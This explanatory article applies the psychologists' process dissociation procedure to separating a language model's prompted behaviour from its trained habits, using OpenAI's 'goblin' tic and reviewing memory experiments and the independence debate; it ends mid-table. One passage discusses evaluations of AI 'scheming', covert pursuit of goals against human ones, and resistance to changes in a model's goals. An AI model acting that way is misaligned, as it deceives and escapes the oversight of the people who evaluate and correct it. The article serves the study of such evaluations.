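# Separating instructed behaviour from trained tendencies in language models with inclusion and exclusion tests

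## The problem and the two-instruction method

The process dissociation procedure is a method in cognitive psychology for estimating how much of a response comes from deliberate control and how much from habit. The American memory psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced it in 1991. Experimenters test people twice on the same kind of task, once with an instruction that agrees with the habit and once with an instruction that opposes it, then estimate the two influences from the two response rates. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face a similar problem. A model's output depends on the instructions in its prompt and on tendencies from its training, and the two often make the same words more likely.

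OpenAI encountered a case of this kind with ChatGPT. Until March 2026, users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added an instruction to be playful before the conversation. Suppose a user with that setting asks why a program keeps crashing, and the answer blames a "little goblin" in the code. The instruction could account for the goblin, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a second possible source, the signal that rewarded the Nerdy style during training. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words.

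The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as all the other settings combined. The instruction could explain this difference, but so could a trained habit, because OpenAI had applied the rewards only under the Nerdy prompt, and a habit acquired there could well show most strongly there. OpenAI found that, over the course of training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion as mentions with it. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy setting, used the words more than its predecessor did. So there was a habit as well as an instruction, and a single mention under the Nerdy prompt could have come from either. Psychologists met the same difficulty in memory tests. In *Attention, memory and consciousness*, a history of Jacoby's work, Balota (2026) gives its guiding principle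 as the idea that no task is "process pure", meaning that none reflects one influence alone.

Habits of this sort form in two stages of training. In pretraining, a network adjusts its internal parameters to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that the network thereby learns to simulate many different characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. According to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, this later stage, called post-training, promotes knowledgeable and helpful responses and suppresses ineffective or harmful ones. In one part of post-training, a reward signal scores the model's answers, and the training algorithm makes highly rated kinds of answer more probable. In another part, the model learns to imitate example answers. At OpenAI,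 some of those examples were earlier model outputs containing creature words, so a tic rewarded in one stage became training material for the next. A prompt is text that the model processes when it is used, and it changes none of the parameters. It usually begins with a system prompt. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for makers of general-purpose AI models, defines a system prompt as the instructions and context that a model receives before a user interaction begins.

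An instruction is text in the prompt that tells the model what to do on this occasion. A trained disposition is a tendency from training to respond in a certain way, which the model has before anyone adds the instruction under study. The ability to follow instructions also comes from training, so both kinds of behaviour depend on it. The contrast is between what a particular piece of text changes and what the model would have done without it.

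### Two conditions and two equations

In an inclusion condition, the instruction and the model's trained tendency favour the same response. In an exclusion condition, the instruction forbids the response that the tendency favours. To study a model's tendency to mention goblins, an experimenter could ask it the same questions twice, telling it to mention a creature in every answer in one run and to leave creatures out in the other.

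OpenAI has used an exclusion instruction in practice. Its staff noticed the goblin references while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent, and the developers added a ban to the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the ban appeared twice and covered goblins, gremlins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

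An exclusion condition is useful by itself, because if goblins keep turning up despite a ban, the ban cannot be their source. Payne (2008), in *What Mistakes Disclose*, a review of the procedure's uses in social psychology, notes that such an opposition test is conservative, since control works against the habit and hides part of it. The test also gives no separate estimates of control and habit. In an experiment Payne uses as an illustration, people tried to draw a red jellybean from one of two bowls. One bowl held 1 red bean in 10 and the other 9 in 100, and most people preferred the larger bowl despite its worse odds. The preference reveals an intuitive pull towards the bigger number but doesn't measure how strong the pull is or how often people reasoned correctly. Later researchers added the missing condition, using choices where calculation and intuition agree, such as 2 winners in 10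 against 21 in 100.

The equations that combine the two halves use two estimated probabilities. The control estimate, C, is the probability that the instruction determines the response. The disposition estimate, A, is the probability that the disposition would produce its response if the instruction did not determine the response.

In the inclusion condition there are two routes to the response. With probability C the instruction determines it. With probability 1 − C the instruction does not, and then the disposition produces the response with probability A. Adding the routes gives

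inclusion rate = C + A(1 − C)

In the exclusion condition the instruction blocks the response whenever it determines the outcome. Only the other route remains:

exclusion rate = A(1 − C)

The right-hand side of the exclusion equation is also the last term of the inclusion equation, so subtraction removes it, and C then gives A:

C = inclusion rate − exclusion rate

A = exclusion rate / (1 − C)

Memory researchers usually write R, for recollection, instead of C. *In defense of functional independence* (Jacoby, Begg and Toth, 1997) gives the last formula as Exclusion/(1 − R). Balota stresses that the inclusion equation can't be solved alone because it has two unknowns. For example, an inclusion rate of 0.80 fits a model in which the instruction has no effect (C = 0, A = 0.80), a model with no disposition (C = 0.80, A = 0), and a model with some of both (C = 0.50, A = 0.60).

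### A worked example

Suppose a model uses a creature metaphor in 80% of its answers when the prompt asks for one and in 30% when the prompt forbids it. Then C = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and A = 0.30/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers in each condition. In the inclusion condition, the instruction determines 500 answers, all of which contain a creature. The disposition puts a creature in 60% of the other 500, or 300, for a total of 800. In the exclusion condition, the instruction again determines 500 answers, none of which contain a creature, and the disposition again puts a creature in 300 of the other 500.

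C = 0.50 means that the instruction determines the outcome half the time. In the exclusion condition, 700 of the 1,000 answers (70%) obey the ban, but this compliance rate overstates the instruction's control. In 200 of those answers, the instruction had no effect and the disposition happened not to produce a creature.

A = 0.60 is a conditional probability, not the share of answers that the disposition accounts for. In the inclusion condition, the disposition accounts for the creature in 300 of the 1,000 answers, or 37.5% of the 800 answers that contain one. That share shrinks if control improves, even when the disposition stays equally strong. The table compares this example with two other invented cases.

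| Invented case | Inclusion rate | Exclusion rate | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| More control, same disposition | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Same control, weaker disposition | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

An exclusion test alone cannot distinguish the last two cases, because a creature appears in 6% of answers in both. Only the inclusion rates show that the dispositions differ by a factor of five.

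Estimates of A are also less precise in the case with more control. The formula for A divides by 1 − C, so small errors in the rates grow large as C approaches 1. With 100 answers in each condition, the standard error of A is about 0.06 in the worked example and about 0.15 when C is 0.90. At C = 1 the formula divides zero by zero, so A is undefined. Payne advises researchers to avoid such ceiling and floor effects by choosing tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, but this is difficult with a model that almost always does as the prompt says.

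### What the equations assume

The algebra is trivial. Whether C and A measure what their names suggest depends on five assumptions:

- Independence: on a given trial, whether one influence operates gives no information about whether the other does, an assumption that memory researchers have disputed at length.
- Invariance: each influence is equally strong in the inclusion and exclusion conditions, so that a ban on goblins does not itself strengthen or weaken the tendency to mention them.
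- Dominance rule: when both influences operate and disagree, the instruction decides the response, although in some tasks the opposite rule fits the data better.
- No guessing: the response has no third source, such as chance or a question that really is about goblins.
- An instruction that the model understood: the model interprets both instructions as the experimenter meant them, so that a forbidden response reflects a failure of control and not a misreading.

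Independence matters because the equations multiply A by 1 − C, which is valid only if neither probability depends on the other. The last two assumptions would be hard to meet in the goblin case. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training examples for other odd creatures, most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a count of creature words would include some that neither the playful instruction nor the habit had produced. The Codex ban also allowed relevant creatures, so a scorer who treated every creature as a violation would record failures of control where the model had obeyed.

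No experiment can prove the assumptions directly. The usual test is for selective influence, where a change to the experiment should alter one estimate but not the other. Dividing people's attention, for example, should reduce control and leave habit unchanged. Payne reasons that if the two influences depended heavily on each other, a change that affected one would probably affect the other too. For a language model, repeating the instruction should raise only C, and removing the goblin rewards from training should lower only A. Another check is to run the model with no instruction about creatures. If the disposition is as strong there as in the other runs, the rate should equal A, which is 0.60 in the worked example. One could run this check on GPT-5.5 using the command OpenAI published for starting Codex without the goblin lines.

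Even when the estimates pass such tests, they support fewer conclusions about a model than about a person. Psychologists associate control with effort, slowness and conscious intention. For a language model, however, C measures only how much the response changes with the instruction, and a high value is not evidence that the model intends anything.

### Why evaluators want the separation

People who test AI systems distinguish what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists propensities, such as discriminatory bias and harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals, among the possible sources of large-scale risk that companies should examine. Its glossary mentions varying the strength of prompts as one way to show that an evaluation is sound.

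Evaluators observe propensities through prompts, which makes trained tendencies hard to separate from instructed behaviour. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) note that current models produce no behaviour without an input. They review experiments on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with human ones. In many of these, the prompt gives a model one goal outright and hints at another. Whether the result counts as scheming or ordinary instruction following depends on why the model pursues one goal over the other, and they object that the experimenters offer no theory of this. They compare these experiments to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, where trainers unwittingly cued the signs they hoped to see. The models may still have bad dispositions, but a test cannot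 establish this if its prompt favours the bad behaviour.

Recent methods for measuring propensities are more rigorous but do not solve this problem. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing tests for often confusing propensity with capability or refusal. It places a model on a scale from −3 to +3 for a trait such as risk aversion. Each test question has a range of levels within which a model should answer well, and the model's successes and failures indicate its level. The researchers use prompts to steer models to different levels. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 28 propensities and recommends system prompts for this steering. The resulting level describes a model and its prompt together. This is reasonable for predicting how that combination will perform,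 and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that levels from one set of questions did predict behaviour on others. But a single level does not show how much of the tendency would remain under a different prompt.

Developers need to separate the two influences because they call for different remedies. Payne argues that some biased errors in people come from a strong impulse and others from poor control, and that the remedy should match the cause. OpenAI tried both kinds of remedy on the goblins. It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, which should weaken the disposition. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so for that model the company relied on the ban in the Codex prompt. A ban can increase control without changing the disposition. In the table's case of more control with the same disposition, creatures appear in 6% of answers with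 the ban, and the equations predict 60% without it.

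## Memory and habit experiments that produced the method

Jacoby developed the procedure in experiments on memory, where deliberate control means consciously recollecting an earlier event. The competing influence is familiarity, the sense of having met something before, which can affect a judgement even when people don't know where it comes from. In these experiments, C estimates recollection and A estimates familiarity or habit. The first work used only an opposition test, and the inclusion condition was added two years later.

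### False fame

Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, asked Canadian students to judge whether names belonged to famous people. The list mixed famous names, such as Christopher Wren, with non-famous ones, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. The students had read some of the names aloud earlier in the session. The researchers expected that reading a name would make it more familiar and that students would mistake this familiarity for fame.

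In the first experiment, 64 students read a list that mixed famous and nonfamous names. Half gave the list their full attention, and the others read it while listening for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits. The full-attention group later judged 25% of the nonfamous names from the list to be famous, compared with 13% of new nonfamous names. The figures for the divided-attention group were almost the same, 25% and 14%, although on a memory test they recognised only 43% of the names they had read, compared with 65% for the full-attention group.

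Familiarity seemed to grow without attention, but recollection could also explain the effect. Half the names on the list were famous, so a student who consciously remembered a name from the list might have taken that as a sign of fame, even though the researchers had explained that it wasn't one.

The second experiment ruled this explanation out. Forty students read a list of only nonfamous names, and the researchers told them so before the fame test. Anyone who remembered reading a name could now be sure it was nonfamous. The table shows the percentage of nonfamous names that students called famous.

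| Attention while reading | Names read earlier | New names | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19% | 31% | −12 |
| Divided | 27% | 17% | +10 |

Recollection cannot explain the 10-point increase in the divided-attention group, because remembering a name would have led a student to reject it. Balota connects this logic with a wider dispute over unconscious perception. The psychologist Daniel Holender had objected that experimenters could not be sure their participants were unaware of the stimuli. In an opposition test, any remaining awareness makes the effect smaller.

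With full attention the effect reversed, and students also took less time to reject names they had read than to reject new ones. The names they had read could still have gained familiarity that recollection was hiding. Jacoby and colleagues reasoned that familiarity could mislead students only about names they failed to recognise, so they estimated its influence by dividing the rate of "famous" responses by the share of names students failed to recognise. Students with full attention recognised 63% of the names they had read, which gives 0.19/(1 − 0.63) = 0.51. Students with divided attention recognised 30%, which gives 0.27/(1 − 0.30) = 0.39. This is the formula for A, with the value of C taken from a separate recognition test.

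The divided-attention group was less willing to call any name famous, so each group's result has to be compared with its own baseline. For new nonfamous names, the same correction gives estimates of 0.31 with full attention and 0.19 with divided attention. Reading a name beforehand raised the estimate by 0.20 in both groups, and Jacoby and colleagues concluded that dividing attention had not reduced the gain in familiarity.

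That equality depends heavily on the recognition scores. The researchers accepted that people probably recollect less often while judging fame than when someone asks them directly about the list, but argued that this would not matter if the error was the same in both groups. However, if students in both groups used only 70% of the recognition that the memory test measured, the gains would be about 0.03 with full attention and 0.16 with divided attention, and so no longer equal. The opposition test still shows that familiarity influenced judgements in the divided-attention group. Measuring that influence requires an estimate of recollection from the same task, which the inclusion condition later provided.

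In a third experiment, all the students read the names under the same conditions, and attention was divided only during the fame test. Students with full attention called 13% of the names they had read famous, and 18% of the new nonfamous names. For students who monitored digits while judging, the figures were 28% and 14%. Recollection can therefore fail when it is needed even if nothing interfered with learning. The researchers excluded 11 students who missed too many digits, and whose fame judgements resembled those of the full-attention group. Jacoby and colleagues suggest that the excluded students could not stop checking their memories. Time can have a similar effect to distraction. *Becoming Famous Overnight* (Jacoby, Brown and colleagues, 1989), a companion study, found false fame 24 hours after people read the names but none on an immediate test.

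### The inclusion condition

Jacoby added the missing condition in his 1991 paper. In its third experiment, as Balota describes it, participants first read some words and solved others as anagrams. They then heard a second set and repeated each word aloud. In the inclusion test, they were to call a word "old" if it had appeared anywhere in the experiment. In the exclusion test, they were to call it "old" only if they had heard it in the second phase.

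If someone had solved a word as an anagram, either recollecting the anagram or finding the word familiar leads them to answer "old" in the inclusion test. In the exclusion test, recollecting the anagram leads them to answer "new", because the word did not come from the second phase. A person who finds the word familiar but cannot recall its source may wrongly answer "old". The rates of "old" answers in the two tests give C and A through the equations in the previous section. Balota writes the inclusion equation as R + F − (R × F), where F is familiarity. This is the same as C + A(1 − C) multiplied out.

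Jacoby compared the results with those of the paper's first two experiments, which had examined divided attention in the inclusion and exclusion tests separately. The estimate of recollection depended strongly on attention, while the estimate of familiarity hardly changed. Differences in participants or procedures between the three experiments could have affected this comparison.

C also measures recollection only in a narrow sense, as memory that lets a person follow the exclusion instruction. Someone may vividly remember a word without remembering whether they read it or heard it. That memory doesn't help them exclude the word, so it counts as familiarity in the equations.

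### Completing word stems

In *Separating Conscious and Unconscious Influences of Memory*, Jacoby, Toth and Yonelinas (1993) varied attention and used both tests in one experiment. Participants studied words with full or divided attention, then completed word stems, which are the opening letters of words. For example, the stem REA__ could become REASON, REACH or REACT. In the inclusion test, participants tried to complete each stem with a word they had studied, and gave the first word that came to mind if they could not remember one. In the exclusion test, they had to complete each stem with a word they had not studied.

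With full attention, people completed about 61% of the stems with studied words in the inclusion test and 36% in the exclusion test. With divided attention, both figures were about 46%. For the full-attention group,

C = 0.61 − 0.36 = 0.25

A = 0.36/(1 − 0.25) = 0.48

For the divided-attention group,

C = 0.46 − 0.46 = 0

A = 0.46/(1 − 0) = 0.46

| Attention during study | Inclusion rate | Exclusion rate | C | A |
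|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Divided | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |

When people studied the words with divided attention, control fell from 0.25 to zero, while the automatic influence changed by only 0.02. People who were then trying to avoid the studied words produced them as often as people who were trying to use them.

Together, the inclusion and exclusion rates fit a simple account in which divided attention left the automatic influence unchanged but took away people's ability to recollect. Either test alone would have been misleading. People found the studied words harder to resist in the exclusion test, which could be mistaken for a stronger habit, and their inclusion results could be mistaken for a general weakening of memory.

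A in this experiment includes a baseline as well as any effect of studying the words, because some people would complete REA__ with REASON without having seen it on a list. Researchers estimate this baseline with stems of unstudied words and look at how far A exceeds it. In a language model, A also measures the whole tendency, so finding the part that one stage of training added requires comparing the model with its version before that stage.

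Asking people for the first word that comes to mind, with no mention of an earlier list, can still pick up deliberate remembering. *Separating Consciously Controlled and Automatic Influences in Memory for New Associations* (Reingold and Goshen-Gottstein, 1996) showed this with unrelated word pairs, such as HORSE and COMET. Participants studied each pair by making up a sentence that linked the two words. Later, they completed COM__ with the studied word more often when the fragment appeared beside HORSE than when it appeared beside a word from another pair. Some psychologists had taken this advantage as evidence of unconscious memory, since nobody had asked the participants to remember anything. Inclusion and exclusion tests showed that it came largely from conscious control. When participants had merely copied the pairs, the advantage appeared to be automatic.

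### The argument from selective influence

Jacoby and colleagues later found a pattern like the word-stem result when they reviewed 20 studies that compared full with divided attention, slow with fast responding, or younger with older adults. According to Balota, the estimate of recollection differed by an average of 0.24 between the conditions or groups compared, while the estimate of automatic influence differed by 0.002.

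Supporters of the method treated this as evidence for independence. The exclusion rate is the probability that the habit operates and control does not. Dividing it by 1 − C gives the strength of the habit on the trials where control fails. If the two influences are independent, the habit is equally strong on all trials, so the formula gives its true strength. If they are not, the formula gives a different value, which shifts as control changes.

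Suppose a habit really operates on 60% of trials, and distraction lowers control from 0.40 to 0.10 without affecting the habit. The table gives the estimates of A for three invented ways control and habit might overlap.

| Relation between control and habit | A when C = 0.40 | A when C = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Control operates only on trials where the habit does too | 0.33 | 0.56 |
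| Control and habit never operate on the same trial | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Distraction would make the habit look stronger if recollection worked only for words that were also familiar, and weaker if recollection and habit never operated together. If the two are independent and distraction does not affect the habit, the estimate of A should stay the same. Provided that the other assumptions hold, violations of independence distort the estimate of A but not that of C, because subtracting the exclusion rate from the inclusion rate removes the habit's contribution however the two overlap.

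A stable value of A does not prove independence, because distraction could change the real habit just enough to cancel the distortion. That coincidence is less plausible across 20 studies with different manipulations than in a single experiment. An average change of 0.002 could still result from increases in some studies and decreases in others, although Balota describes the pattern as consistent. The review also focused on changes that researchers expected to affect recollection, so it tested only one side of the claim.

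The opposite case requires a change that affects the automatic influence (A) but not control (C). Jacoby, Toth and Yonelinas found that the automatic influence in stem completion depended strongly on how closely a word's appearance at study matched its appearance at test. Balota also describes experiments by Lindsay and Jacoby with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in (the controlled response) when the word itself, which they read by habit, may name a different colour. When the proportion of conflicting words rose, the estimate for word reading fell from 0.56 to 0.30, while the estimate for colour naming was 0.84 before and 0.88 after.

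The Stroop result supports selective influence, but it makes A harder to interpret as a fixed disposition, because A changed between the two conditions while participants' ability to read did not. Lindsay and Jacoby had predicted that frequent conflict would lead participants to suppress the influence of the word, which is itself a form of control. A low value of A can therefore mean that a habit is weak or that the situation has already dampened it.

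Distraction can also reduce automatic influences. Rajaram, Srinivas and Travers (2001) found that printed words had less effect on later stem completion when people's attention had been directed to a feature of the words other than their identity. In *Assessing the Dissociability of Recollection and Familiarity in Recognition Memory*, Pratte and Rouder (2012) used confidence ratings in three experiments and found that recollection and familiarity rose together. By then, critics of Jacoby's equations had long disputed the assumption that the two processes are independent.

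### Habits of known strength

Selective influence can show that A changes only when it should, but not that its value is correct. An estimate that was always half the true value would pass the same tests. Nobody knew the true value in the word-stem experiment, because people had formed their habits of word use before they came to the laboratory.

Jacoby and his doctoral student Janine Hay addressed this in 1996 by creating the habits within the experiment. In a training phase, participants repeatedly saw a word such as "knee" beside the fragment b_n_, guessed the completion, and then saw the answer. For some participants the answer was "bend" 75% of the time and "bone" 25% of the time, while for others the split was even. Participants then studied short lists of word pairs, and after each list they had to complete the fragments with the words they had just studied. Memory and habit agreed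 if the list had paired "knee" with "bend", but if it had paired "knee" with "bone", answering "bend" was a slip into habit.

The equations apply to how often people answered "bend". If participants recollected the list on 40% of trials (an invented figure) and otherwise followed the trained habit exactly, the results would be as follows.

| Share of training trials with "bend" | "Bend" rate when the list had "bend" | "Bend" rate when the list had "bone" | C | A |
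|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If the method works, A, the estimate of habit, should match the training percentage. In the experiment it roughly did, a pattern known as probability matching. A doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, *Separating habit and recollection in young and elderly adults* (Hay, 1997), adds further support. It reports selective influence in both directions on the same task. Changing the strength of the habit affected the estimate of habit but not recollection. Changing how fast the pairs appeared, or how long people had to respond, affected only recollection.

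The design also makes the assumption of invariance easier to accept than in the word-stem experiment. Participants had the same instruction on every trial, to recall the word from the latest list, and only the word on that list determined whether the habit helped or hurt. They therefore could not prepare one strategy for inclusion trials and another for exclusion trials. In the word-stem experiment the instruction changed, and a person trying to avoid old words might search memory differently from a person trying to use them.

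This is the human experiment closest to the problem of separating the effects of a language model's instructions from those of its training. The researchers controlled the training, knew how often it had favoured each answer, and then put the resulting habit in conflict with a specific request. Developers could run the same check by training a model to have a known tendency and seeing whether A recovers it. They would also need to measure that tendency directly, because a network trained on a 75:25 mixture may not reproduce that ratio in its answers.

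Hay also used the task to investigate whether older adults make more memory slips because their habits are stronger or because their recollection is weaker. Older adults also did worse than younger ones when the habit led to the right answer, where stronger habits should have helped them. *Separating Habit and Recollection in Young and Older Adults* (Hay and Jacoby, 1999) likewise found that older adults recollected less well but relied on habit as much as younger adults did.

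## The study-time experiments and the dispute over independence

The main evidence that control and habit operate independently was that A, the estimate of automatic influence, stayed the same when only control should have changed. In a series of word-stem experiments reported in *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*, Curran and Hintzman (1995) varied how long people saw each word during study. Longer presentation raised the control estimate, as expected, but it also lowered A.

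This result is strange because extra time with the word REASON might make it come to mind more readily later, or make no difference, but there is no obvious way it could do the opposite. Curran and Hintzman concluded that the drop was an artefact of the equations. They also found correlations between the two estimates in every experiment, which they took as direct evidence against independence. They warned against taking other results from the procedure at face value until someone had checked the assumption thoroughly.

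### How dependence distorts the estimate of A

Suppose control operates on a proportion C of trials and habit on a proportion A. If the two are independent, both operate on C × A of the trials. The covariance, s, is the actual proportion of overlap minus C × A. It is positive when habit operates more often than usual on the trials where control does.

proportion of trials with both = CA + s

In the exclusion condition, habit produces its response only when control does not operate, so the overlap has to come off A:

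exclusion rate = A − (CA + s) = A(1 − C) − s

In the inclusion condition either influence is enough. Adding C and A counts the overlap twice, so one copy has to come off:

inclusion rate = C + A − (CA + s) = C + A(1 − C) − s

The covariance lowers both rates by the same amount, so the estimate of C is still correct. Dividing the exclusion rate by 1 − C gives

estimated A = true A − s/(1 − C)

Dividing by 1 − C could explain the study-time result. Suppose the true A is 0.50 and s is 0.05, however long people study. When C is 0.25, the estimate of A is 0.43. It falls to 0.40 when C is 0.50 and to 0.30 when C is 0.75. So if more study time improved only people's recollection of the list, it would still appear to weaken the automatic influence.

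Moran and Goshen-Gottstein (2015), in *Old processes, new perspectives*, point out that if a treatment strengthens both recollection and familiarity, the growing underestimate of familiarity may mask its gain, and researchers will conclude that only recollection improved. With s at 0.05 again, if C rises from 0.25 to 0.50 while the true A rises from 0.50 to 0.53, the estimate of A stays at 0.43.

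### Redundancy and exclusivity

Independence is one possible relation between the two influences. *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory*, a review of studies of the brain's electrical activity, describes two others. Under redundancy, which it attributes to Joordens and Merikle, everything people recollect also feels familiar to them, but they recollect only some of what feels familiar. Under exclusivity, a person recognises something through one process or the other, but not both.

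Each assumption gives a different formula for A, while C remains the inclusion rate minus the exclusion rate. If redundancy holds, control operates only when habit does, so it adds no responses to those habit would produce in the inclusion condition, and A equals the inclusion rate. If exclusivity holds, control and habit never operate on the same trial, so control suppresses no habitual responses in the exclusion condition, and A equals the exclusion rate. The table applies all three formulas to the 1993 word-stem figures.

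| Assumption | Formula for A | A, full attention | A, divided attention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | exclusion rate / (1 − C) | 0.48 | 0.46 | −0.02 |
| Redundancy | inclusion rate | 0.61 | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| Exclusivity | exclusion rate | 0.36 | 0.46 | +0.10 |

Dividing people's attention left the automatic influence almost unchanged, weakened it or strengthened it, depending on the assumption. The formulas disagree only about the full-attention group. They agree about the divided-attention group because C was zero there, so the automatic influence had nothing to overlap with.

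Redundancy and exclusivity also set the bounds on A that can be established from the two rates. The true A is the exclusion rate plus the proportion of trials on which both influences operate, which is between zero and C. So if the other assumptions hold, A must lie between the exclusion rate and the inclusion rate, whatever the relation between the influences. For the full-attention group, that range is 0.36 to 0.61.

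Few researchers still defend exclusivity, and according to the event-related potential meta-analysis, the evidence on recognition memory has been against it for some time. In the word-stem experiment, exclusivity would also mean that distraction during study made the words come to mind more readily afterwards. Redundancy is harder to dismiss. Attending fully to a word could well make it come to mind more easily, and the stem-completion results of Rajaram, Srinivas and Travers suggest the same. If so, distraction in the 1993 experiment weakened both influences.

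### Jacoby's reply

Jacoby answered that Curran and Hintzman's participants had not done the task the way the equations describe. The equations fit a direct-retrieval strategy, in which people use the stem as a cue to recall a studied word and fall back on whatever comes to mind if that fails. In a generate-recognise strategy, people let a word come to mind first and then check whether it was on the list. They can only check a word that habit has already brought to mind, so control depends on habit, which is the redundancy assumption.

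An invented example shows how this could produce the study-time result. Suppose the studied word is the first to come to mind on 50% of trials, whether people studied it briefly or for longer. When it does, they write it down in the inclusion test. In the exclusion test they write it down unless they recognise it, which they do 20% of the time after brief study and 60% of the time after longer study.

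| Study time | Inclusion rate | Exclusion rate | C | A from the standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Longer | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The automatic influence is 0.50 in both rows, but the formula makes it fall by a third.

Jacoby (1998) tested this explanation in three experiments in *Invariance in Automatic Influences of Memory*. Balota reports that Jacoby reproduced Curran and Hintzman's falling estimate when he used their original instructions. When he changed the instructions to discourage the recognition check, the results were consistent with independence. Under conditions that encouraged direct retrieval, study time and divided attention both affected recollection but left the automatic influence roughly constant. Estimates based on participants' reports of their memories showed a similar pattern.

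The two sides agreed that the equations had failed in Curran and Hintzman's experiments but disagreed about why. *In defense of functional independence* argues that they failed because the conditions for using the procedure were not met, and denies that the failure counts against independence. The estimate of A is wrong in either case, and a researcher who has only the two response rates cannot tell which strategy people used.

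The argument also risks being circular if a constant A counts as evidence for independence and a changing A counts as evidence that participants used the wrong strategy. Jacoby avoided this by manipulating the strategy and showing that the result changed with it. The evidence was less favourable to him in other experiments, which varied how deeply participants processed the words, for example by having them think about a word's meaning or only its surface features. Toth, Reingold and Jacoby had reported in 1994 that deeper processing raised the control estimate and left A unchanged. However, Hirshman (1998), in *On the logic of testing the independence assumption in the process-dissociation procedure*, describes three experiments by Russo, Cullis and Parkin in which deeper processing raised the control estimate and lowered A.

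Richardson-Klavehn, Gardiner and Ramponi (2002), in *Level of processing and the process-dissociation procedure*, tried to reproduce the 1994 result in two word-stem experiments and mostly failed. Estimates of A fell as processing became deeper. Part of the fall came from floor effects, because people who had processed the words deeply almost never produced them when told to exclude them. But the fall persisted when the researchers avoided floor effects. A stayed constant only among participants who were given lenient exclusion instructions and who, according to interviews afterwards, had applied them loosely. These participants had apparently written down words they remembered from the list, which the equations assume nobody does in the exclusion test.

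This suggests that a constant A can come from two errors that cancel out. A defender of the procedure could reply that strict exclusion instructions encourage people to check each word, which brings back the generate-recognise strategy. Even so, an experimenter would have to find instructions strict enough to make people exclude the words they remember without leading them to check each word that comes to mind.

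### What a constant estimate shows

Hirshman argues that even a reliably constant A does not specifically support independence. People who remember a list better usually produce more of its words when they try to and fewer when they try not to, so the inclusion rate rises, the exclusion rate falls, and C grows. A is the exclusion rate divided by 1 − C. Since both of these shrink, A may hardly change.

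For instance, under independence, inclusion and exclusion rates of 0.60 and 0.40 give an A of 0.50, as do rates of 0.70 and 0.30, and rates of 0.80 and 0.20. Across the same three pairs, A would rise from 0.60 to 0.80 under redundancy and fall from 0.40 to 0.20 under exclusivity.

Hirshman recommends testing independence by fitting one model that assumes it and another that includes the covariance, then comparing how well they fit. The standard design doesn't allow this comparison because the second model has three unknowns (C, A and s) and the experiment provides only two rates.

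Another approach is to ask people about both influences on the same trial. In a master's thesis on the false-fame task, Kivi (1995) proposed having participants classify each name as famous and remembered from the list, famous only, remembered only, or neither. The answers would show directly how often the two judgements occur together. Other researchers had people rate their recollection and familiarity for each word on separate scales and found that the two ratings were positively correlated. Moran and Goshen-Gottstein note that people may find it odd to report strong recollection and weak familiarity for the same word, so one rating may influence the other.

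### Correlations and the averaging problem

Curran and Hintzman also cited the correlation between the two estimates as evidence. Jacoby and the psychologist Patrick Shrout replied in 1997 that the equations describe one person responding to one item on one occasion, whereas the correlations came from data combined across items or people. Some words are easier than others both to recollect and to bring to mind, so the two estimates can be correlated across words even if the two influences are independent every time someone attempts a particular word. Jacoby likewise concluded that easily observed correlations are no use for testing the assumptions.

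Hintzman and Curran published a response the same year. As Moran and Goshen-Gottstein explain, researchers normally apply the equations to response rates pooled over many items, which is valid only if the two influences are independent across items as well as on each attempt at a single item. Jacoby and Shrout accepted that pooling could bias the estimates in principle and blamed the pooling itself. Moran and Goshen-Gottstein prefer to describe the same error as a violation of the assumption of independence across items.

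The error can be large. Suppose half the items in an experiment have C = 0.9 and A = 0.9, and the other half have C = 0.1 and A = 0.1, with the two influences independent within each item. The exclusion rate is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both kinds of item, so the pooled rate is also 0.09. The inclusion rates are 0.99 and 0.19, which average 0.59. The pooled estimates are

C = 0.59 − 0.09 = 0.50

A = 0.09/(1 − 0.50) = 0.18

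The estimate of C matches the true average, but the estimate of A is 0.18, well below the true average of 0.50. Where habit is strong, control almost always overrides it in the exclusion test, so strong habits contribute little to the exclusion rate. The bias formula also gives 0.18, since the covariance across items is 0.16 and 0.50 − 0.16/0.50 = 0.18.

The table adds two other invented sets of items. In every row, the true averages of C and A are both 0.50.

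| Half the items | Other half | Covariance | Estimated A |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.9, A = 0.9 | C = 0.1, A = 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
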